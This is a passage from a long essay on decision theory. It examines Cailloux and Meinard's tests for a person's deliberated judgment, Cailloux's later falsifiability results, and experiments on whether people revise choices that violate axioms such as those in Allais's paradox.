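| 2, in words | The model's reply defeats the objection | The objection succeeds, and the model has no reply |
| 3 | The model's counter-argument succeeds | The argument supports the proposition, and the model has no counter-argument |

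One answer is enough for condition 1 because Cailloux and Meinard assume that a client's opinion about what supports a proposition doesn't change. Under the formula for condition 2, a client who accepts an objection today might reject it tomorrow, so no answer can prove that the model has failed. The stricter version suits an analyst better because the analyst has to change the model if the client accepts an objection and the model contains no reply. In either version, a client who finds the model's reply weak hasn't strictly refuted anything, since the reply might convince them another day. An analyst who always relied on that possibility would never have to give up a model.

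The vegetable model fails condition 3. Suppose someone tells the gardener that lettuce should rank above carrots because it is easier to grow. The gardener will probably agree that this supports the ranking, since they can agree without accepting the ranking itself. The model doesn't support that ranking and contains no counter-arguments, so the model isn't operationally valid. The analyst can repair it by adding the claim that the argument from the totals defeats the argument about ease of growing, and then ask the gardener whether it does.

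The gardener might also object that the two criteria shouldn't count equally. The analyst can work out when this would change the ranking. If ease counts w times as much as taste, carrots beat lettuce when 8 + 6w > 5 + 7w, or w < 3, and lettuce beats pumpkins when 5 + 7w > 7 + 3w, or w > 0.5. Carrots always beat pumpkins because they score higher on both criteria. So the analyst can reply that the ranking stays the same as long as ease counts for more than half as much as taste and less than three times as much. But a gardener who hates weeding may care about ease ten times as much as taste. Lettuce would then beat carrots, and the analyst should rethink the ranking.

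The analyst can finish checking condition 1, because it covers only the arguments in the model. Conditions 2 and 3 cover all of S*, which may be infinite and the analyst hasn't seen. Cailloux and Meinard say that questioning the client can provide the information needed to check a model. This is true of any single objection or argument, but no finite interview could cover them all. An analyst can therefore discover that a model isn't operationally valid, but can't complete a test showing that it is.

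### The biodiversity budget, question by question

Cailloux and Meinard's longer example is the politician deciding whether to propose more spending on biodiversity. The proposal draws on a real postal survey in Switzerland. In *Measuring impartial preference for biodiversity*, Meinard, Remy and Schmid (2017) used the survey to try out a cheap, repeatable method they had developed for measuring how much people value biodiversity. According to Cailloux and Meinard, biodiversity ranked below retirement schemes and public transport, but above foreign relations, order and security, and culture and leisure.

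The topic contains a single proposition, t, that the politician should propose the reform. In the analyst's model, the survey argument s supports t, reply r1 defeats objection c1, and reply r2 defeats objection c2. The interview goes as follows.

| | Question | Answer the model needs | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the survey, s, support the proposal? | Yes | The model is wrong |
| 2 | Does it defeat s that the survey's measure is crude (c1)? | Either | |
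| 3 | Does it defeat c1 that people's preferences about biodiversity are themselves rough (r1)? | Yes, if c1 defeats s | The analyst needs another reply |
| 4 | Does it defeat s that biodiversity in general is too abstract to value (c2)? | Either | |
| 5 | Does it defeat c2 that abstract ideas influence many people's decisions (r2)? | Yes, if c2 defeats s | The analyst needs another reply |
| 6 | Does any other argument on the analyst's list defeat s? | No | The analyst needs a reply to it |

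Question 6 covers the two replies and the three composite arguments formed by adding r1, r2 or both to s. The question matters because r1 could backfire. A politician who hears that voters have only rough preferences about biodiversity might conclude that few of them would change their vote over it, and that the survey is a poor guide to an election.

If all the answers fit the model, the analyst concludes that the politician's deliberated judgment is {t}. If the politician ever accepts c1 or c2 against s, the decisive argument must be a different one, such as the composite that contains both replies. Cailloux and Meinard's procedure relies on the closure condition from Theorem 1, which guarantees that repaired arguments work, and doesn't test that argument directly.

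The analyst could rely less on that condition by also asking the politician whether c1 defeats the full composite argument and whether c2 does. A yes to either question would show that the composite isn't decisive. Two noes would be weaker evidence, because the politician might say yes later, but they would show that the politician doesn't immediately reject the repaired argument.

Condition 3 does not apply in this interview because the model supports the only proposition in the topic. It would apply to a rival analyst who thinks the politician's deliberated judgment leaves the reform out. The rival would need an answer to every argument for the reform, including those unrelated to the survey, such as the usefulness of wild insects to farmers. If the politician agrees that one of these arguments supports the reform and the rival's model contains no answer to it, the rival's model is wrong.

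The interview tests only eight arguments, so the conclusion depends mainly on the assumption that no argument outside the list supports t or defeats an argument on the list. A reworded version of c1 is enough to make that assumption false.

### Testing against a clear and covering set

Theorem 2 allows the analyst to run a shorter test. If Sγ is a clear and covering set of arguments, the analyst needs to check condition 2 only on the objections in Sγ, and condition 3 only on the arguments in Sγ for propositions that the model doesn't support. With eight arguments, the analyst could finish in one meeting.

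The earlier proof needs only a small change. A clear and covering set contains enough decisive arguments to settle the topic. If the model supported a proposition that wasn't justifiable, a decisive argument in Sγ would always trump the model's argument for it, and the shorter version of condition 2 would still require a reply that can't exist. If the model left out a justifiable proposition, a decisive argument in Sγ would support that proposition, and condition 3 would require a counter-argument that can't exist.

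The assumption about unseen arguments is now much weaker, because it only requires Sγ to make them unnecessary. A reworded version of c1 is not a problem if r1 also defeats it.

The shorter test can miss a new kind of objection. Suppose the politician is running for office outside Switzerland, and someone points out that the people in the survey were Swiss and won't be voting. Nothing on the analyst's list answers this. If the politician always accepts the objection against s and all three composites, nothing defeats it, and there are no other arguments for the reform, then t is untenable. The politician could still have given every answer needed for the model, because the shorter test is confined to Sγ. The analyst therefore needs separate grounds for thinking that Sγ is covering.

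Cailloux and Meinard describe three ways to understand the conditions. An analyst could treat them as axioms, meaning minimal assumptions about arguments and how the client reasons. They could also be empirical hypotheses, which researchers might support by showing that the overwhelming majority of people react to the eight arguments in the required way. Or they could be rules the client agrees to follow, such as not changing their mind because of their mood. The client might later regret agreeing, and Cailloux and Meinard accept that the process would then fail.

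A promise can make the client's answers steadier, but it can't supply an objection that nobody has mentioned. Evidence from other people could help more with the Swiss survey, particularly if researchers invited participants to raise their own objections. But this politician may not fit a pattern that holds for most people.

When the conditions fail, the definition of a deliberated judgment still applies, and Cailloux and Meinard think the analyst can still look for decisive arguments directly. But a model that passes the test is no longer guaranteed to be valid.

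### Reactions to sequences of arguments

Cailloux's later definition doesn't require separate judgments about support and trumping. An analyst shows a person a sequence of arguments and records what the person chooses. In the abstract of the 2023 talk on this definition, Cailloux describes deliberated preferences as judgments that compare two options and argues that theories about them need to be falsifiable. The abstract appears in the *Conference Program* of LAMSADE, the laboratory at Université Paris-Dauphine where Cailloux works.

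*Studying deliberated preferences*, the abstract of a later talk by Cailloux, describes the new approach as a response to limitations of previous definitions. It mentions citizens' assemblies, whose organisers lack systematic criteria for deciding when deliberation has succeeded. Cailloux's *Curriculum vitae* at LAMSADE lists publications up to 2025 but no paper on deliberated preferences, so the definition and results below come from the slides of a talk about ongoing work. The slides state some results without proof.

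Cailloux's slides use the example of teachers considering a "flipped classroom", in which students study the material at home and practise in class. There are fifty arguments, including studies and personal experience. After hearing some of them, a teacher can choose the flipped classroom, choose the classical approach or have no preference. A teacher's "attitude" specifies which of these responses they would give after every possible sequence of arguments. The slides show part of the attitudes of two teachers, Alexis and Olivier.

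| Arguments heard, in order | Alexis | Olivier |
|---|---|---|
| None | flipped | not given |
| a1 | classical | not given |
| a1, then a2 | flipped | flipped |
| a2, then a1 | not given | classical |

A decisive argument must determine the person's choice whenever it is one of the last two arguments. Olivier's choice depends on the order of a1 and a2, so neither is decisive for Olivier. If Alexis chooses the flipped classroom whenever a2 is last or second to last, then a2 is decisive for Alexis, and the flipped classroom is Alexis's deliberated preference, even though a1 alone turned Alexis against it.

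A person can have only one deliberated preference. Suppose argument a were decisive for one option and argument b for another. After hearing a and then b, the person would have to choose both options, because both arguments are among the last two heard. This is impossible, because an attitude specifies only one choice for each sequence of arguments. If a and b were the same argument, the same contradiction would arise after the person heard it alone.

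This proof shows why the definition refers to the last two arguments. If winning when heard last were enough to make an argument decisive, someone who always agrees with the latest speaker would have decisive arguments for both sides. Requiring the argument to win no matter how long ago the person heard it would also rule this out, but the definition would then not allow the argument's effect to wear off.

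A drawback of choosing two is that a decisive argument must keep its effect after any one further argument, but not after two. Suppose Alexis hears a2, then two discouraging studies, and now prefers the classical approach. The argument a2 can still be decisive, and the flipped classroom can still be Alexis's deliberated preference, because a2 is no longer among the last two arguments Alexis heard.

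The 2020 definition allows ties, as with the two conflicting weather forecasts. Under the 2023 definition, a teacher who finds the two sides equally strong has either a deliberated preference for "no preference" or no deliberated preference at all.

The two definitions also describe changes of mind differently. The 2020 definition allows for the client's mood, while the 2023 definition makes the choice depend only on the person and the sequence. That dependence is easier to observe, but the 2023 definition doesn't fit a teacher who reacts differently to the same sequence on a bad day.

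### Exposure to arguments can't be undone

Once Alexis has heard a2, the analyst can find out how Alexis reacts to a1 after a2, but no longer how Alexis would have reacted to hearing a1 first. Any record of one person's choices therefore follows a single growing sequence, such as a3, then a3 and a4, then a3, a4 and a1. Fifty arguments form 2,450 ordered pairs, and each teacher can hear only one of those pairs first.

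Different teachers can hear different sequences, but this only partly solves the problem. Suppose 60 per cent of the teachers who hear only a1 choose the flipped classroom, and so do 60 per cent of a similar group who hear only a2. The share who would choose it whichever argument they heard could be anything from 20 to 60 per cent. The groups' answers can't narrow this range, because nobody was in both groups.

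As a result, if there are at least two arguments, no record can prove that someone has a particular deliberated preference. Suppose a teacher's record starts with a1. However long it becomes, it can't show how the teacher would have reacted to hearing another argument first, or to hearing a1 second. A decisive argument would have to win in these cases too, so for every argument there is at least one untested case in which it might have failed. This problem wouldn't arise with a single argument heard once, because there would be no other order.

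### Indicative, verifiable and falsifiable theories

Cailloux therefore considers what kinds of theory an analyst could use. A theory here means any claim that rules out at least one possible combination of attitudes.

A theory is indicative if an analyst can use it to infer something about a person's deliberated preference from some of that person's reactions. One example is the theory that anyone who chooses the flipped classroom after hearing argument a1 and then argument a2 deliberately prefers it. The claim that more teachers deliberately prefer the flipped classroom than the classical approach is not indicative, because it only compares the number of teachers who prefer each. An analyst would want an indicative theory because they could then conduct a short interview instead of an impossible series of observations.

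A theory is verifiable if some possible set of observations would prove it. Cailloux states that no indicative theory is verifiable when there are at least two arguments. For example, suppose Alexis chooses the flipped classroom after a1 and then a2. To prove the theory, the analyst would have to establish that Alexis deliberately prefers the flipped classroom, which no record can do.

Read literally, the result has exceptions. One arises with the same theory about Alexis alone, which is that if Alexis chooses the flipped classroom after a1 and then a2, Alexis deliberately prefers it. If Alexis instead chooses the classical approach after those arguments, the theory is true and the analyst has verified it, but only because it no longer makes a prediction. The result does hold in the case an analyst cares about, where Alexis's answer leads to a prediction.

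If analysts can't prove useful theories, they can at least look for theories that observations could refute. In Cailloux's final definition, a theory is falsifiable if, whenever it is false, the analyst could actually make an observation that would reveal this. Cailloux first considers requiring only that some possible observation would refute the theory, but anyone could then make an untestable theory falsifiable by adding an unrelated testable claim.

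| Theory | Falsifiable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every teacher chooses the flipped classroom after hearing only a1 | Yes | One teacher who doesn't is enough to refute it |
| Alexis would choose it after hearing only a1 or after hearing only a2 | No | Alexis can't hear both arguments first |
| At least one teacher chooses it after hearing only a1 | Only if the number of teachers is finite | The analyst would have to ask all of them |

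By this standard, the simple claim "Alexis deliberately prefers the flipped classroom" isn't falsifiable either. Suppose Alexis would choose the classical approach after any single argument and the flipped classroom after any longer sequence. No argument is decisive, because each one fails when Alexis hears it alone, so the claim is false. But if the analyst starts with a1, Alexis will choose the flipped classroom from the second argument onwards. Those choices will be consistent with a2 being decisive, and the analyst can't go back and present a2 first.

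The analyst can avoid this by naming the argument. The theory "The argument a2 is decisive for Alexis in favour of the flipped classroom" is falsifiable, because if it is false, Alexis would choose something else after at least one sequence with a2 among the last two arguments. The analyst could observe that choice by presenting that sequence from the start. The theory is also indicative, because it implies what Alexis deliberately prefers. Cailloux asks whether there are attitudes for which no true theory is both falsifiable and indicative. There are none if at least one person has a decisive argument, because a theory that names that person and argument is true, falsifiable and indicative.

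Theories about named people don't help with a new client. Cailloux calls a theory anonymous if it would remain true when people exchanged attitudes, and gives a sufficient condition for a true theory to be both anonymous and indicative. Suppose at least one teacher deliberately prefers the flipped classroom, and a list of ten arguments includes, for every teacher who doesn't, an argument that is decisive for one of the other two answers. Then a teacher who hears all ten in turn and chooses the flipped classroom after each must deliberately prefer it, because otherwise one of the arguments would have changed their choice.

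This gives the analyst a short, practical interview, but it depends on the list much as the 2020 test depends on a covering set. If the list omits the one argument that would have changed a teacher's mind, the interview gives the wrong result. The condition also requires every teacher to have a deliberated preference. A teacher who always agrees with the latest speaker has none but would still pass the interview if all ten arguments favoured the flipped classroom.

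## Do people change their choices when given arguments?

A deliberated judgment depends on how a person would react to arguments. Experimenters have studied this by letting people make a choice, giving them a reason to change it, and letting them choose again. Most of these experiments grew out of a dispute over two choices that the French economist Maurice Allais presented in 1952.

### Allais's two choices

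In the first choice a person picks p1 or q1, and in the second they pick p2 or q2. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, gives the original prizes, in millions of French francs:

| Option | Prizes |
|---|---|
| p1 | 100 for certain |
| q1 | 500 with probability 0.10, 100 with probability 0.89, nothing with probability 0.01 |
| p2 | 100 with probability 0.11, nothing with probability 0.89 |
| q2 | 500 with probability 0.10, nothing with probability 0.90 |

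Allais held that very prudent people would choose p1 and q2. In the first choice, someone might take the certain fortune because they are unwilling to risk even a 1 per cent chance of getting nothing. In the second choice, they will probably get nothing either way, so they might as well try for the larger prize.

Expected utility theory rules this combination out. Let u(x) be the utility of winning x million francs. Choosing p1 over q1 implies

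u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0), so 0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0).

Choosing q2 over p2 implies

0.10 u(500) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(100) + 0.89 u(0), so 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(100).

These contradict each other, whatever the three utilities are.

Leonard Savage's "sure-thing principle" makes the conflict easier to see. Suppose a draw from 100 numbered tickets determines the prizes:

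| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| q1 | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| p2 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| q2 | 0 | 500 | 0 |

According to Savage's principle, a person choosing between two options should ignore any event in which both have the same outcome. Tickets 12 to 100 have the same outcome in p1 and q1, and the same outcome in p2 and q2. Without those tickets the two choices are identical, so the person should choose either p1 and p2 or q1 and q2. Mongin points out that people in the debate often confused this principle with the independence axiom. Savage's principle applies to events, such as drawing a particular ticket, while the independence axiom applies to lotteries described only by their probabilities.

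Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, recount that Savage violated his own theory when he first faced Allais's choices and then convinced himself that he had made an error. He kept his first choice and reversed his second. His theory didn't determine which choice to change, since reversing the first instead would also have made him consistent.

Allais drew the opposite lesson. Mongin argues that Allais meant the example as a claim about how rational people choose, although economists later treated it mainly as evidence about how people actually behave. *On rereading Savage* (2021) describes the dilemma as whether to modify our preferences or our axioms.

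### Gilboa's test of rationality

In 2010 the decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa proposed letting people judge for themselves whether their own choices are irrational. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, in which someone explains an axiom to a person and shows them how their choices violate it. If the person then wants to change the choices, the choices were irrational for that person. If the person wants to keep them, they were rational for that person, even if somebody else would regard them as a mistake.

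Gilboa's test resembles Cailloux and Meinard's non-paternalism, because the person has the last word. But the test needs only one explanation, and a person who keeps their choices because they misunderstood the explanation still counts as rational. A deliberated judgment would also have to take account of a clearer explanation, any objections to it and any replies to those objections.

### Hearing the case against one's own choice

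In an earlier experiment of this kind, in 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a version of Allais's choices with imaginary money. Those who broke the sure-thing principle then read an argument for following it, and those who followed it read an argument for Allais's pattern. When they all chose again, breaking the principle was still the most common response. The result is at most suggestive, because the sample was small and no real money was at stake.

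Humphrey and Kruse repeated the experiment online with 147 people and real prizes. Herweg and colleagues credit them with confirming the result to modern standards. Participants made 30 choices between lotteries, two of which tested the sure-thing principle. They then saw those two choices again, with an argument for choosing differently. They were told that the argument came from "some economists" and that they didn't have to follow the economists' suggestion. After they made the two choices again, the computer picked one of each participant's 32 decisions and paid them the result.

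| | Followed the principle afterwards | Broke it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it at first (87 people) | 54 | 33 |
| Broke it at first (60 people) | 32 | 28 |

The number of people who broke the principle only rose from 60 to 61, but 65 people (44 per cent) changed sides after reading a single argument. Many of the original choices were therefore shallow preferences in Cailloux and Meinard's sense.

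The arguments also changed which violations were common. At first, Allais's pattern was about as common as its reverse, in which people take the risk in the first choice and play safe in the second. Afterwards, 50 people followed Allais's pattern and 11 followed the reverse. There is no well-known argument for the reverse pattern, and 16 of the people who started with it switched to following the principle. The arguments seem to have made violations that are hard to defend less common, while increasing those that have a defence.

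Humphrey and Kruse conclude that Allais's argument was more persuasive than Savage's, because 31 people switched from following the principle to Allais's pattern and only 16 switched the other way. But many more people read Allais's argument. The 31 were 36 per cent of a group of 87, while the 16 were at least 38 per cent of a group of at most 42. By that measure, Savage's argument was at least as persuasive among the people it was meant for. Herweg and colleagues report that a follow-up by Humphrey and Kruse, published in 2025, again found that people often kept choices that violated the axiom.

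### Choosing a rule and then breaking it

In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Nielsen and Rehbeck first asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. Participants could either have a rule applied to a future choice or make that choice themselves. Six of the rules were standard axioms, such as transitivity, which the experimenters illustrated with coloured circles standing for unspecified lotteries. The other six were the opposites of these axioms, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A", and were included to identify people who would accept any rule an experimenter offered.

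On average, participants selected the axioms about 85 per cent of the time and the opposites about 10 per cent of the time. They then made 33 choices between lotteries, many of them taken from earlier experiments in which people had violated the axioms. Participants who had selected an axiom were no better at following it than those who hadn't.

The experimenters then showed participants each conflict between a rule they had selected and their choices. Participants could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone. Of the 468 conflicts with the standard axioms, participants resolved 47 per cent by changing their choices to fit the axiom and 13 per cent by dropping the axiom. They left 37 per cent in place. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes, though they don't claim that all are.

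The people who left the conflict in place are hard to explain under this interpretation, because they still said they wanted to follow a rule that their choices broke. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect that some were tired. Participants left 31 per cent of conflicts in place at their first opportunity to revise and 40 per cent at their last, although the difference could be due to chance.

In a second experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck tested only the independence axiom, with 500 people online. Participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31 per cent of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31 per cent as well. The opposite rule is senseless, so some of the revisions, including those made to fit the real axiom, probably came from confusion or a habit of obeying rules. People who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection were more likely to change their choices than to drop the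 axiom, while high scorers did the two about equally often.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reproduced the published laboratory results from the original data and code, but objected to how Nielsen and Rehbeck had pooled the axioms. Some axioms had four times as many questions as others, and people who made many violations were counted many times. When Bayle and colleagues corrected for this as far as they could and looked at each axiom separately, people revised significantly more often for the real axiom than for its opposite in only two cases, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The latter requires someone who chooses A from A, B and C to also choose A from A and B.

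They then tested the second of these axioms on 451 new participants online. Those who had selected and violated the rule corrected an average of 21 per cent of their violations of the real axiom, compared with 7 per cent for its opposite. The difference is clear, but most violations of the real axiom remained uncorrected.

Bayle and colleagues go too far when they say that people do not see violations of the other four axioms as mistakes. Few participants had selected the opposite rules, so the comparisons are weak. Participants corrected 79 per cent of the 52 violations of the consistency axiom, which requires people to make the same choice when the same question comes up again. This was the highest rate for any axiom, and the axiom failed the test only because there were too few violations of the opposite rule (seven) for a strong comparison.

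### Reconsidering more than once

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The students often answered the same question differently when its form changed, for example when one version described a gamble in two stages and the other listed the final chances. The experimenters then showed them the two answers side by side and asked whether it made sense for them to be the same or different. The students could change either answer, both or neither.

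Of these students, 237 came back two to four weeks later and went through the procedure again. They revised their original answers 46.0 per cent of the time when the answers were inconsistent, but only 1.9 per cent of the time when shown a pair that already agreed. By the end of the second session, inconsistencies had fallen from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent of the possible number, and circular preferences from 38.1 to 5.3 per cent.

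Benjamin and colleagues split the independence axiom into six simpler requirements. As people repeatedly reconsidered their choices, they came closer to meeting all but one. The exception, "irrelevance of background counterfactuals", concerns whether people should judge outcomes by comparison with what might have happened instead. This may help explain why Allais's pattern survives arguments. Winning nothing with q1 is worse than winning nothing with q2 if the person keeps thinking about the certain fortune they turned down.

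The experiment is the closest of these to Cailloux and Meinard's idea. Benjamin and colleagues say that reconsidered choices should be closer to what a person would choose after full deliberation without cognitive errors, and they admit the experiment doesn't fully achieve those conditions. But people reconsidered pairs of answers rather than a body of arguments, and nobody gave them a developed case for leaving the answers inconsistent.

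### What the figure of 70 per cent counts

Herweg and colleagues, whose paper first circulated in 2024, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Nielsen and Rehbeck. They report that roughly 70 per cent of axiom violations are intentional and 30 per cent are mistakes, but these figures cover only some of the violations.

The main analysis covers 237 people at the University of Bonn and four axioms, or 948 pairs of a person and an axiom. For each pair, Herweg and colleagues recorded whether the person broke the axiom at first, whether they broke it after a chance to revise, and whether they wanted the axiom to choose for them in the end.

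| Result | Cases | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Never broke the axiom | 561 | 59% |
| Broke it, then accepted it and corrected the choices ("mistake") | 73 | 8% |
| Broke it, went on breaking it and finally declined it ("intentional") | 167 | 18% |
| Anything else | 147 | 16% |

The 70 per cent figure is based on the 240 cases that were either mistakes or intentional, of which 167 were intentional. It excludes everyone who kept both the axiom and a choice that broke it, which was a common response in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment.

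"Intentional" is also too strong a word for some of the 167 cases. In 71 per cent of them, the person had declined the axiom from the start and never changed their mind. Someone who lost interest halfway through the experiment could end up in this group by doing nothing, while a "mistake" always required the person to change something. Nielsen and Rehbeck also point out that declining a rule in their design is hard to interpret, because a person may agree with the rule and expect to follow it without help.

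Herweg and colleagues did try to give people a visible reason to break the axioms. One of their choices was between the following lotteries, with prizes in euros:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0 | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| L2 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20 per cent chance of €30, but L1 offers a 42 per cent chance of €9 and L2 only 38 per cent. L1 is therefore better by the axiom of first-order stochastic dominance, which requires people to prefer a lottery that gives at least as high a chance of reaching every prize level and a higher chance of reaching some. Yet a person who fears regret may choose L2 because, in the last column, L1 pays nothing and L2 pays €30.

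When the experimenters showed another 112 people the same lotteries as plain lists of prizes and chances, nobody broke the dominance axiom. The share of intentional violations of the other three axioms stayed about the same. So the table seems to have caused the dominance violations, but a visible reason for regret doesn't explain why people stood by their violations of the other axioms.

### Why the results differ

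Part of the disagreement comes from whom the experimenters counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people to resolve a conflict only if they had selected the axiom, which excluded anyone who rejected it from the start. When Herweg and colleagues excluded such people from their own data, the share of intentional violations fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom, from 73 to 43 per cent for transitivity and from 45 to 13 per cent for dominance.

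The experimenters also explained the axioms differently. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants saw a general rule and decided whether they wanted it for all their choices. A rule about coloured circles looks sensible, and the picture gives no reason to break it. Humphrey and Kruse's participants saw an argument about two lotteries they had just chosen between, and the argument for Allais's pattern gave a reason for the exception. People may well accept "ignore what the options have in common" as a general rule and still reject it when the common part decides whether one of the options is certain. Neither reaction is obviously the considered one, because an abstract rule makes its drawbacks hard to see, and a concrete case can lead people to mistake a passing fear of regret for a principle.

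Slovic and Tversky, like Humphrey and Kruse, gave each person only the argument against their own choice. This could exaggerate how often people switch, because they see no argument for their first choice. In a 2022 doctoral thesis, Kruse compared this format with one in which people read both arguments, and found no difference in how often they switched. Perhaps most people already had the case for their first choice in mind. The result suggests that the one-sided format doesn't inflate the overall rate of switching, but different people could have switched in each format.

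People may also change a choice to please the experimenter or to look consistent. Nielsen and Rehbeck told participants that their choices were inconsistent with the rule. Herweg and colleagues criticise this wording, and say that the absurd opposites may have made the real axioms look better than they would have alone. They left the opposites out, called each axiom a "choice assistant", and told people only which option it would have picked. Average support for the axioms was 61 per cent, compared with 85 per cent in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, but the two experiments also used different people and some different axioms.

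Each check on this kind of pressure has gaps. Benjamin and colleagues' 1.9 per cent shows that people rarely change an answer just because they are invited to, but the answers in those cases were already consistent, so nobody was under pressure to remove an inconsistency. Humphrey and Kruse found that 53 per cent of the people who read Savage's argument followed it, compared with 36 per cent for Allais's, and say that obedience alone would have produced equal rates. But the group that read Savage's argument included everyone with the reverse pattern, whose original choices were harder to defend. Nielsen and Rehbeck's opposite rules are a better check, and online they changed people's choices as effectively as the real axiom did.

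Whether people change their choices also depends on the axiom. The table compares the share of conflicts in which Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory participants changed their choices to fit the rule with the share of intentional violations among Herweg and colleagues' 240 cases. Branch independence is the closest of these axioms to the sure-thing principle, because it requires people to ignore a part that two lotteries have in common.

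| Axiom | Nielsen and Rehbeck: changed to fit the axiom | Nielsen and Rehbeck: changed to fit its opposite | Herweg and colleagues: intentional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 79% of 52 | 43% of 7 | 75% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 78% of 63 | 14% of 42 | not tested |
| Transitivity | 66% of 41 | 0% of 22 | 73% |
| Branch independence | 55% of 22 | 25% of 8 | 91% |
| Independence | 34% of 96 | 24% of 29 | not tested |
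| Stochastic dominance | 29% of 194 | 44% of 16 | 45% |

Bayle and colleagues suggest that people correct violations of simple axioms and fail to notice violations of complicated ones. This fits the second column fairly well, since the top three axioms don't involve mixing lotteries and the other three do. It doesn't fit the last column, because transitivity is simple but most of the clear violations of it in Bonn were intentional, while dominance had the lowest share of intentional violations. The particular lotteries probably matter as much as the axiom. Herweg and colleagues chose lotteries that might give people a reason to break each axiom. Their version of consistency was also harder to recognise, because it required people to treat two lotteries as equivalent when they looked different but had the same chances.

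The most plausible reading is that people readily correct a violation when they can see it and have no reason for it. They are less willing to do so when they have a reason, and there is a good one for Allais's choices. The overall percentage of "mistakes" therefore depends heavily on which lotteries the experimenters used.

### Do people restore a defeated argument?

All these experiments stop after one exchange, but a deliberated judgment also depends on how people respond when an objection is answered. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied this under the name "reinstatement".

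In two experiments published in 2010, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues gave people short everyday arguments and asked how confident they were in the first argument's conclusion. In one example, the first argument is that Alex's car will stop because its battery isn't working. The second is that the battery must be working, because Alex had it changed today. The third is that nobody can have changed it today, because the garage was closed.

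Confidence in the first argument's conclusion fell when people saw the second argument, which objected to the first, and rose when they saw the third, which replied to the objection, but it didn't return to its original level. In Dung's theory, the reply would make the first argument fully acceptable again. People seem to keep some of the doubt an objection raises, even after they see a reply to it.

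Confidence might recover only partly because people don't fully trust the reply, since another garage could have been open. The objection might also have reminded them that people replace car batteries. If average confidence on a seven-point scale falls from 6 to 2 and then rises to 4, everyone may have half recovered, or half of the people may have recovered completely and the rest not at all. Cailloux and Meinard's trump relation has no degrees, so an analyst would have to ask each person whether the objection still defeats the argument.

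Rahwan and colleagues also tested a harder case, in which two replies contradict each other but either would defeat the objection. For example, two witnesses might give incompatible accounts of where a suspect was, both of which rule out his alibi. Dung's grounded extension accepts neither reply, so it doesn't restore the original argument, whereas each of his preferred extensions accepts one of the replies and does restore it. People's confidence recovered about as much as it did with a single reply, which suggests that the preferred extensions better describe how people reason.

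Later tests gave mixed results. In 2018, Marcos Cramer and Mathieu Guillaume had people evaluate small sets of arguments alone, discuss them in groups and then answer again. The preferred extensions again predicted the answers better than the grounded extension. In 2019 they used larger sets of three to eight arguments and showed participants a diagram of which arguments attacked which. The grounded extension was then one of the two best predictors, and some participants appeared to use a simple strategy that matched it. Which theory fits best seems to depend on how complicated the arguments are and how the experimenter presents them.

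Cailloux and Meinard's closure condition concerns a new version of the argument with the reply built in, so incomplete recovery isn't a direct problem for them. In the car example, the new version would be "The battery isn't working, and nobody can have changed it today because the garage was closed, so the car will stop." An experimenter could test whether people trust this version more than the three separate arguments. If the doubt remained, closure would look doubtful for real people, and so would the proof that relies on it.

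### A closer test

The table compares the revision experiments with what the definition of a deliberated judgment requires.

| Experiment | What people had to consider | Was there a reply to it? | Opportunities to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovic and Tversky; Humphrey and Kruse | One argument against their choice | No | One |
| Nielsen and Rehbeck; Bayle and colleagues | A rule they had selected and a choice that broke it | No | One for each conflict |
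| Herweg and colleagues | A rule and all the choices that could break it | No, though most displays could suggest regret | One |
| Benjamin and colleagues | Two answers that should match | No | Several, over two sessions for some people |

A person who switches after reading Savage's argument shows, at most, that the argument defeats their original reason in one perspective, and so that this reason, as they understood it, isn't decisive. The switch doesn't show that the new choice is justifiable, because the person may not have heard how Allais would reply. Keeping a choice shows even less, since a better version of the same objection might succeed later. The experiments therefore can't show whether anyone's deliberated judgment includes the sure-thing principle.

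A closer test would begin with the right topic, which in Allais's case could contain four propositions, one for each pair of choices a person could make, such as "I should choose p1 and q2". Savage's argument counts against two of these pairs but doesn't favor either of the other two, so some people might have more than one justifiable answer.

The experimenters would then need a collection of arguments, preferably with some from earlier participants. For example:

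- s: choose p1 and q2, because a certain fortune is worth more than a gamble, but a small chance of a fortune isn't worth protecting.
- c: tickets 12 to 100 make no difference to either choice, so whatever is right in the first choice is right in the second.
- r: they do make a difference, because someone who turns down a certain fortune and draws ticket 1 will regret it for the rest of their life.
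- d: regret fades, and nobody should give up a good chance of 500 million to avoid it.
- s′: a longer version of s that includes r and an answer to d.

Participants would say which arguments defeat which, as well as what they would choose, because the choice alone is ambiguous. Someone who accepts r might say that drawing ticket 1 is worse under q1 than under q2, because only q1 adds the regret. That person could accept the sure-thing principle and still choose p1 and q2, and anyone who looked only at their choices would wrongly conclude that they reject it.

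Nobody can unhear an argument, so a study would have to give different people the arguments in different orders, which could show how much the order matters in general. Five arguments can come in 120 orders, so a study with ten people for each order would need 1,200 participants. The experimenters should also include some irrelevant arguments, to find out how many people change their choices regardless of what they read, and ask participants to restate each argument in their own words.

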